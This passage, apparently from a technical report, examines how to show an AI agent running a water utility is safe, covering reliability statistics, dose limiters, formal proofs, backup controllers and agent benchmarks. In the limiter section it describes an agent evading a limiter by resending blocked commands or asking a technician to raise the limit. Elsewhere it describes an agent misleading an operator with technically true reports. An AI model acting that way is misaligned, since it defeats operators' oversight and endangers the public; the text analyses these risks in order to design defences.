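The same formula applies to the water agent. Suppose its engineers aimed for at most one harmful overdose in a million plant-years, which is 100 times stricter than the utility's target.

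| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the stricter goal | Failure-free plant-years needed for 95% confidence in the target | Years at 100 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 | 520 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 90% | 7,500 | 75 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor needs no trial because the prior already contains the conclusion. The method makes this dependence on the prior visible, which is an advantage over an arbitrary prior, but the assessor must still get the 90% from elsewhere.

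A developer's track record is weak evidence that its next agent will meet the goal of one disaster in a million plant-years. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts out ignorant: after n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful agents out of eight would give 90%. But a success here means an agent that meets the goal, and nobody could have established that for even one of the eight. The next agent would also have to resemble the others closely, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

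Zhao and colleagues suggest a better basis for prior confidence, a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. In a car, this might be a device that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. In the waterworks, it would be a protective layer on the dosing pump, and the prior confidence would then mostly concern that layer rather than the agent.

### Long tasks and small errors

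The expression (1 − p)ⁿ also describes a single long task. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 95% of such tasks to be free of errors, each action would have to be about 99.995% reliable. A utility that tests its agent only on short tasks may therefore overestimate how well the agent will do on long ones.

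However, an agent's errors are often not independent. If it misreads a work order at the start, many of its later actions will be wrong for the same reason. If errors were just as common on average but came in bunches of ten, about 90% of the 1,000-action tasks would contain no error, and the rest would go badly wrong. This could be safer or more dangerous than scattered errors, depending on whether ten related mistakes do more harm than ten separate ones.

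An agent can also notice and correct its mistakes. If it caught 95% of its errors before they mattered, about 95% of the tasks would end well instead of 37%. The agent can catch an error in a pump schedule by rereading it before the pump starts, but it can't take back a chlorine dose that has already entered the mains. Self-checking is also less reliable when the same model does the work and the check, because an agent that mistook milligrams for grams in a dosing instruction may well make the same mistake on the second reading.

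The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for any real agent. To find out how errors cluster and how many the agent repairs, testers have to run whole tasks of realistic length, and each run counts as one trial rather than a thousand.

### Whether an agent's trials count

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will meet, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. For a pressure controller, engineers can take the test inputs from years of gauge readings. The water agent's inputs include whatever the staff ask of it, and staff will probably ask for more as they come to trust it. If they do, two years of routine requests are poor evidence about the third year. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for inputs that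 make the agent fail, and they can repeatedly send an input that would occur by chance only once in a million times.

One remedy is to estimate the failure rate separately for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for machine-learning components in safety-related systems. The utility would keep separate counts for storms, sensor faults and plants with patchy records, so thousands of calm days could not hide poor performance in storms. The drawback is that each count would contain far fewer trials.

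The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied an assessor who knows how often a safety monitor failed but not whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A waterworks log that recorded only "wrong dose", not whether the dose was too high or too low, might have the same defect.

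#### When the version changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible. Repairs count as changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, which only another long failure-free run can rule out.

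Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's evidence still counts if the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90% prior confidence in it. If the assessor is 99% confident that the update made it no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement can be higher for the new version because the 90% prior confidence was in the old version, and the assessor has only a weaker belief linking the two.

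On the same assumptions, a water utility that had already collected its 7,500 plant-years would need about 2,000 more after an update in the 99% case and about 19,000 more in the 80% case. With 100 plants, that would take about 20 or 190 years. Developers replace their models far more often than that, so the utility would have to start a new trial long before it finished the current one.

In June 2026, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) proposed a machine-readable certificate that ties test evidence to one specific version of an agent, in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. With the certificate, the utility would know when its evidence was out of date, but it would still have to gather new evidence.

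#### When copies fail together

Running the agent at 100 plants collects plant-years 100 times faster than running it at one. But 100 copies of one model share its flaws, and neighbouring plants share the same storm, so their results may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that when results may depend on one another, conservative confidence at first rises with failure-free testing, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. One explanation is that an unbroken run of successes fits both a safe system and an unsafe one whose results tend to repeat. An assessor who assumes independence can reach the most optimistic answer that the evidence allows.

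Having several different agents check one another gives less protection if they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli give this calculation to warn against it. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

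Ordinary testing can easily miss such joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the tester might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which is another reason they might fail on the same work order. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diverse components probably improve safety significantly, but that engineers can rarely say by how much.

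### Simulation, deliberate search and extrapolation

If the utility can't wait 300 years, it can try to simulate them. Butler and Finelli recognised that their argument might not apply to a system that makes few decisions and can be tested much faster than real time. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so it gains little from faster testing. The water agent might qualify if it sets the dose once an hour. At that rate, 30,000 plant-years contain about 263 million decisions. If each simulated decision takes ten seconds and costs one cent, 1,000 copies working in parallel would finish in a month for about $2.6 million.

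A large company can afford that, so computing time may no longer be the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing shifts the doubt to the simulated environment and the method of deciding whether each answer is right. If the simulated sensors never drift, even 30,000 simulated plant-years don't test how the agent handles drift. A program that grades 263 million doses must almost never mistake a harmful dose for a safe one.

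Testers can save more effort by concentrating on dangerous situations and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose a storm coincides with a failed chlorine sensor once in 100 plant-years. If the agent causes a harmful overdose in fewer than one in 100 such storms, they will lead to less than one overdose in 10,000 plant-years. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 varied and realistic simulated storms without an overdose, instead of 30,000 plant-years. But these storms alone could then account for all the overdoses the target allows, so the utility would have to set a stricter limit for them to leave room for other hazards. It would also need a good estimate of how often such storms occur. This kind of method is called importance sampling. Salako and Muhammad report that researchers have applied it to complete self-driving systems and that it typically depends on detailed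 data or a validated simulation.

For open-ended agents, the harder part is thinking of situations to test. Tuan and Sanyal used formal descriptions of industry rules to generate 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, then checked the scenarios against 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48% of the requirements, compared with 33% for a common approach based on invented user profiles. Its advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction. The method left more than half of the requirements untested, and many hazards at a waterworks appear in no regulation.

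They also describe a simulated check that found a rare kind of error. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation revealed that the agent missed two matches because a rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester who thinks of accents can find that fault in minutes, whereas random trials with English names would never find it. But finding a fault doesn't show how often it occurs, and a search that finds nothing may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, give very low confidence when nobody understands in detail how a model works.

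The remaining option is to measure common failures and extrapolate to rarer ones. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs whose developers had removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell along a fairly regular curve, from 98% to less than 0.1%, as six bugs were found. They extended the curve to the level that flight software requires and calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

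Testers could extrapolate a language model's failure rate without waiting for bugs in this way. They might measure how often the model fails on each of many prompts, project how often it would fail on the worst prompt in a much larger set, and then run the larger set to check the projection. But they could check it only at failure rates high enough to observe in a feasible number of tests. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to every statistical model of very rare failures, which experiments can refute at moderate reliability but can't confirm at very high reliability. A method that correctly predicted failures at one in a million decisions would be valuable to the water utility, whose target works out at about one harmful dose in 88 million. The utility would still have to assume that the same trend continues over the remaining factor of 88.

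## Mathematical proof and hard limits on the agent's actions

A test covers only the cases somebody ran, while a mathematical proof can cover every case a model of the system allows. This makes proof attractive to a utility that would otherwise need 30,000 failure-free plant-years. The utility could try to prove that the agent never orders a dangerous dose, or that the equipment around it never delivers one.

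Nobody knows how to prove that an agent built on a large language model will always follow a rule about its conduct, such as never approving a loan above an applicant's limit. Tuan and Sanyal explain that existing methods for verifying neural networks deal with the robustness of a single network and don't cover rules of this kind. Model checking, which searches through the states a system can reach, needs a precise rule for how one state leads to the next, and language-model agents have no such rule. By contrast, engineers can routinely prove that a piece of equipment never delivers a dangerous dose, at least when the equipment is simple.

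### The dose limiter

Suppose the utility fits each dosing pump with a limiter, a separate device that blocks any dose above a maximum. The limiter fails on at most one in 100 demands, where a demand is a dangerous command that it has to block. The utility's target is one harmful overdose in 10,000 plant-years, so the agent may issue a dangerous command once in 100 plant-years:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

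Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 plant-years without a dangerous command, by the rule of three. A utility with 100 plants could finish in three years. It would have to count blocked commands as failures of the agent, because the trial would otherwise miss dangerous commands that the limiter stopped. The limiter must be tested too, but engineers can do this on a test bench by sending it 300 excessive commands.

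Under IEC's rules, an ordinary control system can't be assumed to fail dangerously less often than once in about 11 years, so the utility might need a better limiter that fails at most once in 880 demands. The agent would then need only about 34 plant-years of testing without a failure, which would take about four months at 100 plants. Improving a simple device is usually much easier than testing a complicated agent for longer.

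Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the limiter shares no cause of failure with the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) attaches the same condition to redundant components. If the agent and the limiter rely on the same flow meter and it reads too high, the agent orders too much chlorine and the limiter lets it through. If only 5% of dangerous commands came from a shared fault like this, the limiter would miss about 6% of them instead of 1%, and overdoses would be six times as frequent as the target allows. A second meter would help, unless a technician calibrated both with the same faulty instrument.

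The agent must also be unable to change the limiter. A physical switch for the maximum dose is safer than a password, since software access limits have failed in practice. An agent could get past the limiter without altering it. If the limiter fails at random one time in 100, an agent that sends a blocked command 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through. The limiter should therefore lock the pump after the first attempt until an operator resets it. An agent that writes work orders could ask a technician to raise the maximum, and the technician would need to know to refuse.

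### A world model, a specification and a proof

A limiter that checks only the pump's feed rate can't determine how much chlorine customers will drink, because that also depends on how much water is flowing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", a general way to obtain guarantees about outcomes. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this certificate.

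For the waterworks, the world model could be one line of arithmetic. The chlorine concentration in milligrams per litre equals the grams of chlorine fed per hour divided by the cubic metres of water flowing per hour. The flow meter is imperfect, so the model assumes only that the true flow is within 10% of the reading. An example specification is that the concentration must never exceed 4 milligrams per litre.

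If the meter reads 500 cubic metres an hour, the true flow is at least 450. The verifier can therefore approve any feed up to 1,800 grams an hour:

1,800 ÷ 450 = 4

A larger flow would only dilute the chlorine further. The proof covers every flow in the range, and it holds regardless of why the agent requested the dose.

Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that can't. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, stresses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be accurate in this sense but doesn't have to be exact. It can give a range for the flow instead of a single value, as long as the true flow stays in that range.

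The proof makes safety depend on the accuracy of the model instead of the agent's behaviour. If the true flow were only 300 cubic metres an hour, a dose the verifier had approved would give 6 milligrams per litre. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that sets the dose hourly takes 8,760 steps a year. Even if the model were wrong only once in a million hours, the formula would allow up to a 0.9% chance of failure each year, almost 90 times the utility's target. Many errors in the model would not cause an overdose, so the real risk should be lower, but the utility would need other evidence to say how much lower.

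The paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. World models range from black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels support a strong guarantee. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. At level 8, the tests come with a bound on how much they leave uncovered, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for a person to read. The flow calculation reaches level 10, but only because its specification covers so little.

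### A backup controller

Engineers don't have to prevent every bad decision by an agent if another part of the system can correct the bad ones in time. They have long paired a complex controller with a simple, verified one that takes over near a limit. In a version called the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann recommends, they only have to prove that the simple controller can still recover the system when it takes over, not that the complex controller will keep the system safe.

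Suppose the water in a storage tank must never fall below 1 metre. Customers can lower it by at most half a metre an hour, and the backup controller needs an hour to get the pumps running, so the backup must take over while the level is still at least 1.5 metres. Each hour, a monitor calculates how low the water could be an hour later if the agent left the pumps off. If the level is at least 2 metres now, it will still be at least 1.5 metres then, so the agent may keep control. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

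This argument holds for any agent, whether brilliant, broken or under an attacker's control. It depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup working, and on customers never lowering the tank's level by more than half a metre an hour. A burst main could drain the tank faster than that. The utility also loses some of the savings it wanted from the agent, because the agent can't let the tank fall as far as a perfect scheduler could while waiting for cheap electricity.

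Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar backup in their design for a self-driving car. Monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and the backup follows a smaller set of safety rules that depend on weaker assumptions. Such a backup suits tank levels because they change slowly and the pumps can restore them. It is less useful for chlorine because it can't take back a dose that has reached customers.

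### Three layers of guarantees

A limiter and a backup controller don't check whether the agent understood its instructions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that no single safeguard can check the agent's plan, surroundings and physical movements, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

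The "user layer" checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that omits the water or schedules a visit during rest hours. The "operational layer" then checks current conditions. It cancels the visit to Room 15, which is closed for a clinical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The "functional layer" works while the robot moves, stopping it when a resident enters the corridor and limiting the force of its arm.

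Each layer has a contract consisting of an assumption and a guarantee. When the assumption holds, the layer provides its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. The operational layer, for instance, assumes that the plan it receives includes only authorised rooms. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = p(U) × p(O | U) × p(F | O, U)

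Here p(O | U) is the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds if the user layer's does, and the last factor is defined the same way. If each factor is 0.99, their product is about 0.97.

With the dose limiter, an overdose requires both the agent and the limiter to fail, so their small failure probabilities multiply. Bensalem and colleagues' layers, by contrast, guard against different dangers, so the system counts as failing if any layer fails, and the failure probabilities roughly add up. For the system to fail only once in 10,000 years, each layer could fail only about once in 30,000 years. The design makes clear which layer should catch which danger, but it doesn't make rare failures any easier to rule out.

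Bensalem and colleagues leave several problems unsolved:

- **Estimating the probabilities.** Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so the usual statistical methods, which assume independent trials, don't apply. The uncertainty in the three estimates also accumulates. When the developer updates the model, somebody has to estimate the probabilities again.
- **Shared models.** If one language model runs several layers, a single flaw can make them all fail at once. This makes the estimate of total risk too pessimistic, because the failures overlap, and a safe system might not pass. Between an agent and its dose limiter, the same overlap would be dangerous.
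- **Changing conditions.** An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. The researchers want guarantees that weaken gradually instead, but this requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning.
- **Several agents.** The user layer checks instructions from a person. It doesn't check messages from other agents, which can mislead an agent even when no single message is openly malicious.

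Turning informal wishes and policies into rules that software can check is also unfinished work, and all the user layer's guarantees depend on it.

### Harms that are hard to specify

Chlorine, pressure and tank levels have known safe ranges. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automated controllers, but that writing them gets harder as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

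The water agent could do this kind of harm by misleading an operator. For example, it could truthfully report that chlorine was normal at every plant with a working sensor, and the operator may not notice that three sensors were not working. The report would pass even if the utility required every figure to match the plant's records. Such a rule is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the utility cares about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can closely match people's judgements of harm in normal situations and still fail once an AI system optimises for it.

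A better specification would refer to what the operator comes to believe, which requires a model of the operator. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. This works well for a pedestrian who might step into the road, because a car can slow down enough to be safe whatever the pedestrian does. But if the operator's possible behaviours include skimming every report, hardly any report will be provably safe.

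Another difficulty is that limits on individual actions may not limit their combined effect. Suppose the agent may raise an alarm threshold by up to 2% a week to reduce false alarms. If it raises the threshold by 2% every week, the threshold will be 2.8 times as high after a year. Tuan and Sanyal define a formal operating envelope that lists an agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and level of autonomy. Under their definition, a sequence of actions complies if every step complies, so the envelope would allow all 52 increases unless one of its rules limited the total increase.

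Once somebody thinks of a rule about the total, the utility can easily add it. Software can also enforce rules about the order of actions, and Bensalem and colleagues cite a system called Agent-C that enforced such rules perfectly in retail and airline tests. It is much harder to anticipate unrelated actions that are dangerous together. An agent might postpone an inspection, delay a spare part and move a night shift, each for a sensible reason. The plant would then have one worn pump and no one on hand to notice when it stopped.

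Specifying safety for the whole plant avoids some of these difficulties. Nobody has to define the correct reading of a work order if a limiter keeps the chlorine within a safe range however the agent reads it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can formally define what it means for a car to be safe, even though they can't define what it means to recognise every object correctly. The approach works only for harms that show up in something the plant can measure and correct in time.

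### What the UK programme has built

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that powerful AI could work in critical operations, such as energy networks, behind a "gatekeeper" that provides mathematical guarantees. In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to develop guarantees for sectors including infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

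ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the decision to the rapid improvement of general-purpose models, which he expected to bring many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical equipment, although the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

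The £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Ammann, who now directs the programme, lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its focus on cybersecurity has put off the test that would matter most to a utility, an AI system controlling a plant under a guarantee.

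Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power and water systems. This firewall could keep the water agent, or somebody who had taken control of it, away from the limiter's settings. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four engineering fields, including power systems, and found limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring for agents in all four.

### Critics, and the falling cost of proof

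In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that bugs in the code would not cause a failure, not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would leave the other 80%.

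Ammann replies that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that others can examine them. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the science and technology lead of ARIA's programme, adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. These replies answer the charge that the method promises certainty, but showing that a particular model is good enough still takes just as much work, which for the water agent includes finding out how often flow meters fail.

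Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks combined with tamper-resistant hardware. A utility that reaches its agent over the internet can't inspect the developer's servers the way an inspector can take apart a simple dose limiter and compare it with its design.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, called the approach "vaporware" in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He complained that advocates argue guarantees are feasible by referring to closed, well-understood settings, but argue they are necessary by referring to current or near-future AI in general. Ammann had already conceded that the method is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open, but said it is a good fit for problems such as managing electrical grids. For the water agent, setting chlorine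 doses is a closed problem, but writing work orders and reports is not.

The labor that proofs required used to be a strong objection on its own. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, reports that it took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with only 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced that labor. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, and for 44% and 27% in the other two programming languages tested. A small, separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that found it.

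However, the benchmark supplied the specifications. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of possible attacks may omit a real one, so it planned for an independent team to try to break each verified system during every eight-week round of work. Dickson expects AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world or deciding what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, since AI can also criticise a draft specification and generate cases its writers missed. For example, an AI reviewer could point out that a rule against exceeding 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre would allow the agent to add none. The utility's engineers would still have to set the minimum and decide what the agent should do when a storm makes it hard to stay within both limits.

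## Controlled tests of agents and how well they predict behaviour in use

A utility that has proved its dose limiter sound still doesn't know how well its agent will do the rest of the job, such as planning repairs or explaining an alarm to an operator. The utility can test this by giving the agent tasks in a copy of the plant, where mistakes do no harm. Researchers have built many standard sets of test tasks, called benchmarks, and usually report only the share of tasks each agent completes. That figure doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task again, or how much damage it does when it fails.

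### Running the same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what the success rate leaves out. They derived four properties of a reliable system from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. Such a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), can indicate when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety).

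Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its airline tasks, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

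Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in each model's output where possible. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors and the changing load on the developer's servers.

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average it over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task therefore scores

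(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

and its chance of completing a task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Another agent might always succeed at 80% of the tasks and always fail at the rest. Its success rate would also be 80%, but its consistency would be 1, and it would complete 80% of the tasks five times in a row. A plant could find out which tasks this agent fails and give those to people. It couldn't do this with the agent whose consistency is 0.36, because that agent could fail at any task on any day.

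With only five runs per task, chance can make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on every task will complete about a third of them in all five runs, and each of those counts as perfectly consistent. Over many tasks, its measured consistency score would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. An earlier version of the study scored agents too low, because a statistical correction meant for small samples reduced the score for every task with mixed results to zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group publishes its results.

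Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order may not matter when an agent is looking up a flight, but it can in a plant, where a technician has to isolate a pump before opening it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do the same task.

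### Reworded instructions, injected faults and self-assessment

The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its original success rate, capping the score at 1. An agent whose success rate fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. They reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Separately, they made tools and logins fail with 20% probability, and they altered the names and formats of the data that the tools returned.

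Most agents coped well with the faults and the altered formats. They differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions, especially on GAIA, where several models did much worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with few possible actions can misread an instruction slightly and still choose the right one, whereas on an open task a small misreading can lead to an entirely different course of action. If they are right, sensitivity to wording is a particular problem for open-ended agents.

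The good results on faults are less reassuring for a plant, where faults can be harder to detect. A drifting chlorine sensor still gives plausible readings, whereas a failed login produces an error message that alerts the agent to the problem.

To assess predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then measured calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent's confidence matches its results, so it succeeds at 80% of the tasks about which it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5.

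Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench and has sometimes worsened on GAIA. The most successful agent on Princeton's website completes 80% of its tasks, yet its discrimination is 0.54. Its confidence roughly matches its overall success rate but barely distinguishes the tasks it will fail from those it will complete. An operator who relied on that agent to ask for help with doubtful decisions would get little protection.

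### Two years of small gains

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The way the scale works explains some of this. An agent can be consistent by always failing. The weakest agent on the website completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.72 for consistency, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completes about 71%. Robustness had little room to rise because even weak agents scored close to 1. The lowest- and highest-ranked agents differ mainly in predictability, where they score 0.43 and 0.84. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the average. Consistency has changed least, and it may matter most to somebody who has to rely on an agent every day.

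Rabanser and colleagues added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 after their first round of results. All four were noticeably more successful than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. In late November 2026 the website had no results for later models, so it is unknown whether the finding holds for them.

#### Why safety stays out of the average

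The safety score is

1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does)

with a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm. Consider an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. It scores 0.99. If its other three scores average 0.85, including safety would raise its overall reliability to 0.885, so the catastrophes would make the agent look better. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint.

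Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. But 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 runs. If an agent broke no rules in any of them, the rule of three would show, with 95% confidence, that it breaks rules in fewer than about 2.3% of runs.

#### What the study leaves open

Neither benchmark involves a critical environment, and the study excludes deliberate attacks. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken rules and how badly, and it can make mistakes. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest success rate.

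The researchers used only one harness, the software around the model, for each benchmark. The same group's results on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, suggest that the choice of harness matters a great deal. According to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on CORE-Bench with a different harness and corrected grading that the group declared the benchmark solved.

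### A simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents in conditions much closer to those of a control room. The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has automatic controllers, 22 alarms, spare pumps and 11 independent safety functions. The agent supervises the controllers and can change their targets, reduce the plant's throughput or start a spare pump, but it can't disable the safety functions.

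Each of 20 scenarios includes one to three faults, such as a pump failure, a drum leak or a loss of condenser cooling. If nobody intervenes, the plant stops in 18 of the 20.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested four small language models and five ways of vetting an agent's proposals. The simplest checked only whether the plant could carry out the command. Another had the same model review the proposal in a second call. The other three used a simulation to predict the next 30 minutes, applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, or did both.

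| Model | Plant stops with no further check | Second call to the same model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than an empty control room, which is a low standard. When a single pump failed, the agent usually needed only to start the spare. A trained operator would have done that, and a simple automatic rule might have too. The experiment included neither, so it can't show whether an agent would improve on what a real plant already has.

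A plant stop usually means that a safety function shut the plant down before anything dangerous happened, so the benchmark mainly measures how well an agent keeps production going. The cases where an agent made matters worse are more direct evidence about safety. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. When a drum was leaking, the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped at minute 23 of the simulation instead of minute 46. Adding a second call to the model did harm overall in these runs, with 11 stops compared with nine for the unchecked agent.

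More information didn't reliably help. In some extra trials, GPT-5 nano and a larger model, GPT-5 mini, kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already running dry, even though they had the figures for its level. The simulation check could catch such mistakes, but it used an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no real plant has such a copy.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be luck. They also paused the plant's clock while the agent was thinking. With Mistral 7B and the simulation check, an average decision took 405 seconds, nearly seven minutes. In the fastest scenario, a pump fails at minute 10 and the plant stops just before minute 17. Even if the agent had noticed the fault immediately, its answer would have arrived at about the time a real plant stopped. GPT-5 nano without a check needed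 about eight seconds.

### Power grids and hospitals

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses a simulated local electricity grid with 26 solar installations. The grid's operator has limited how much power the installations may export, and an agent considers requests to relax these limits. Relaxing them too far would push the voltage above its permitted maximum. A common safeguard is a program that simulates the grid and approves a request only if the predicted voltage stays within bounds.

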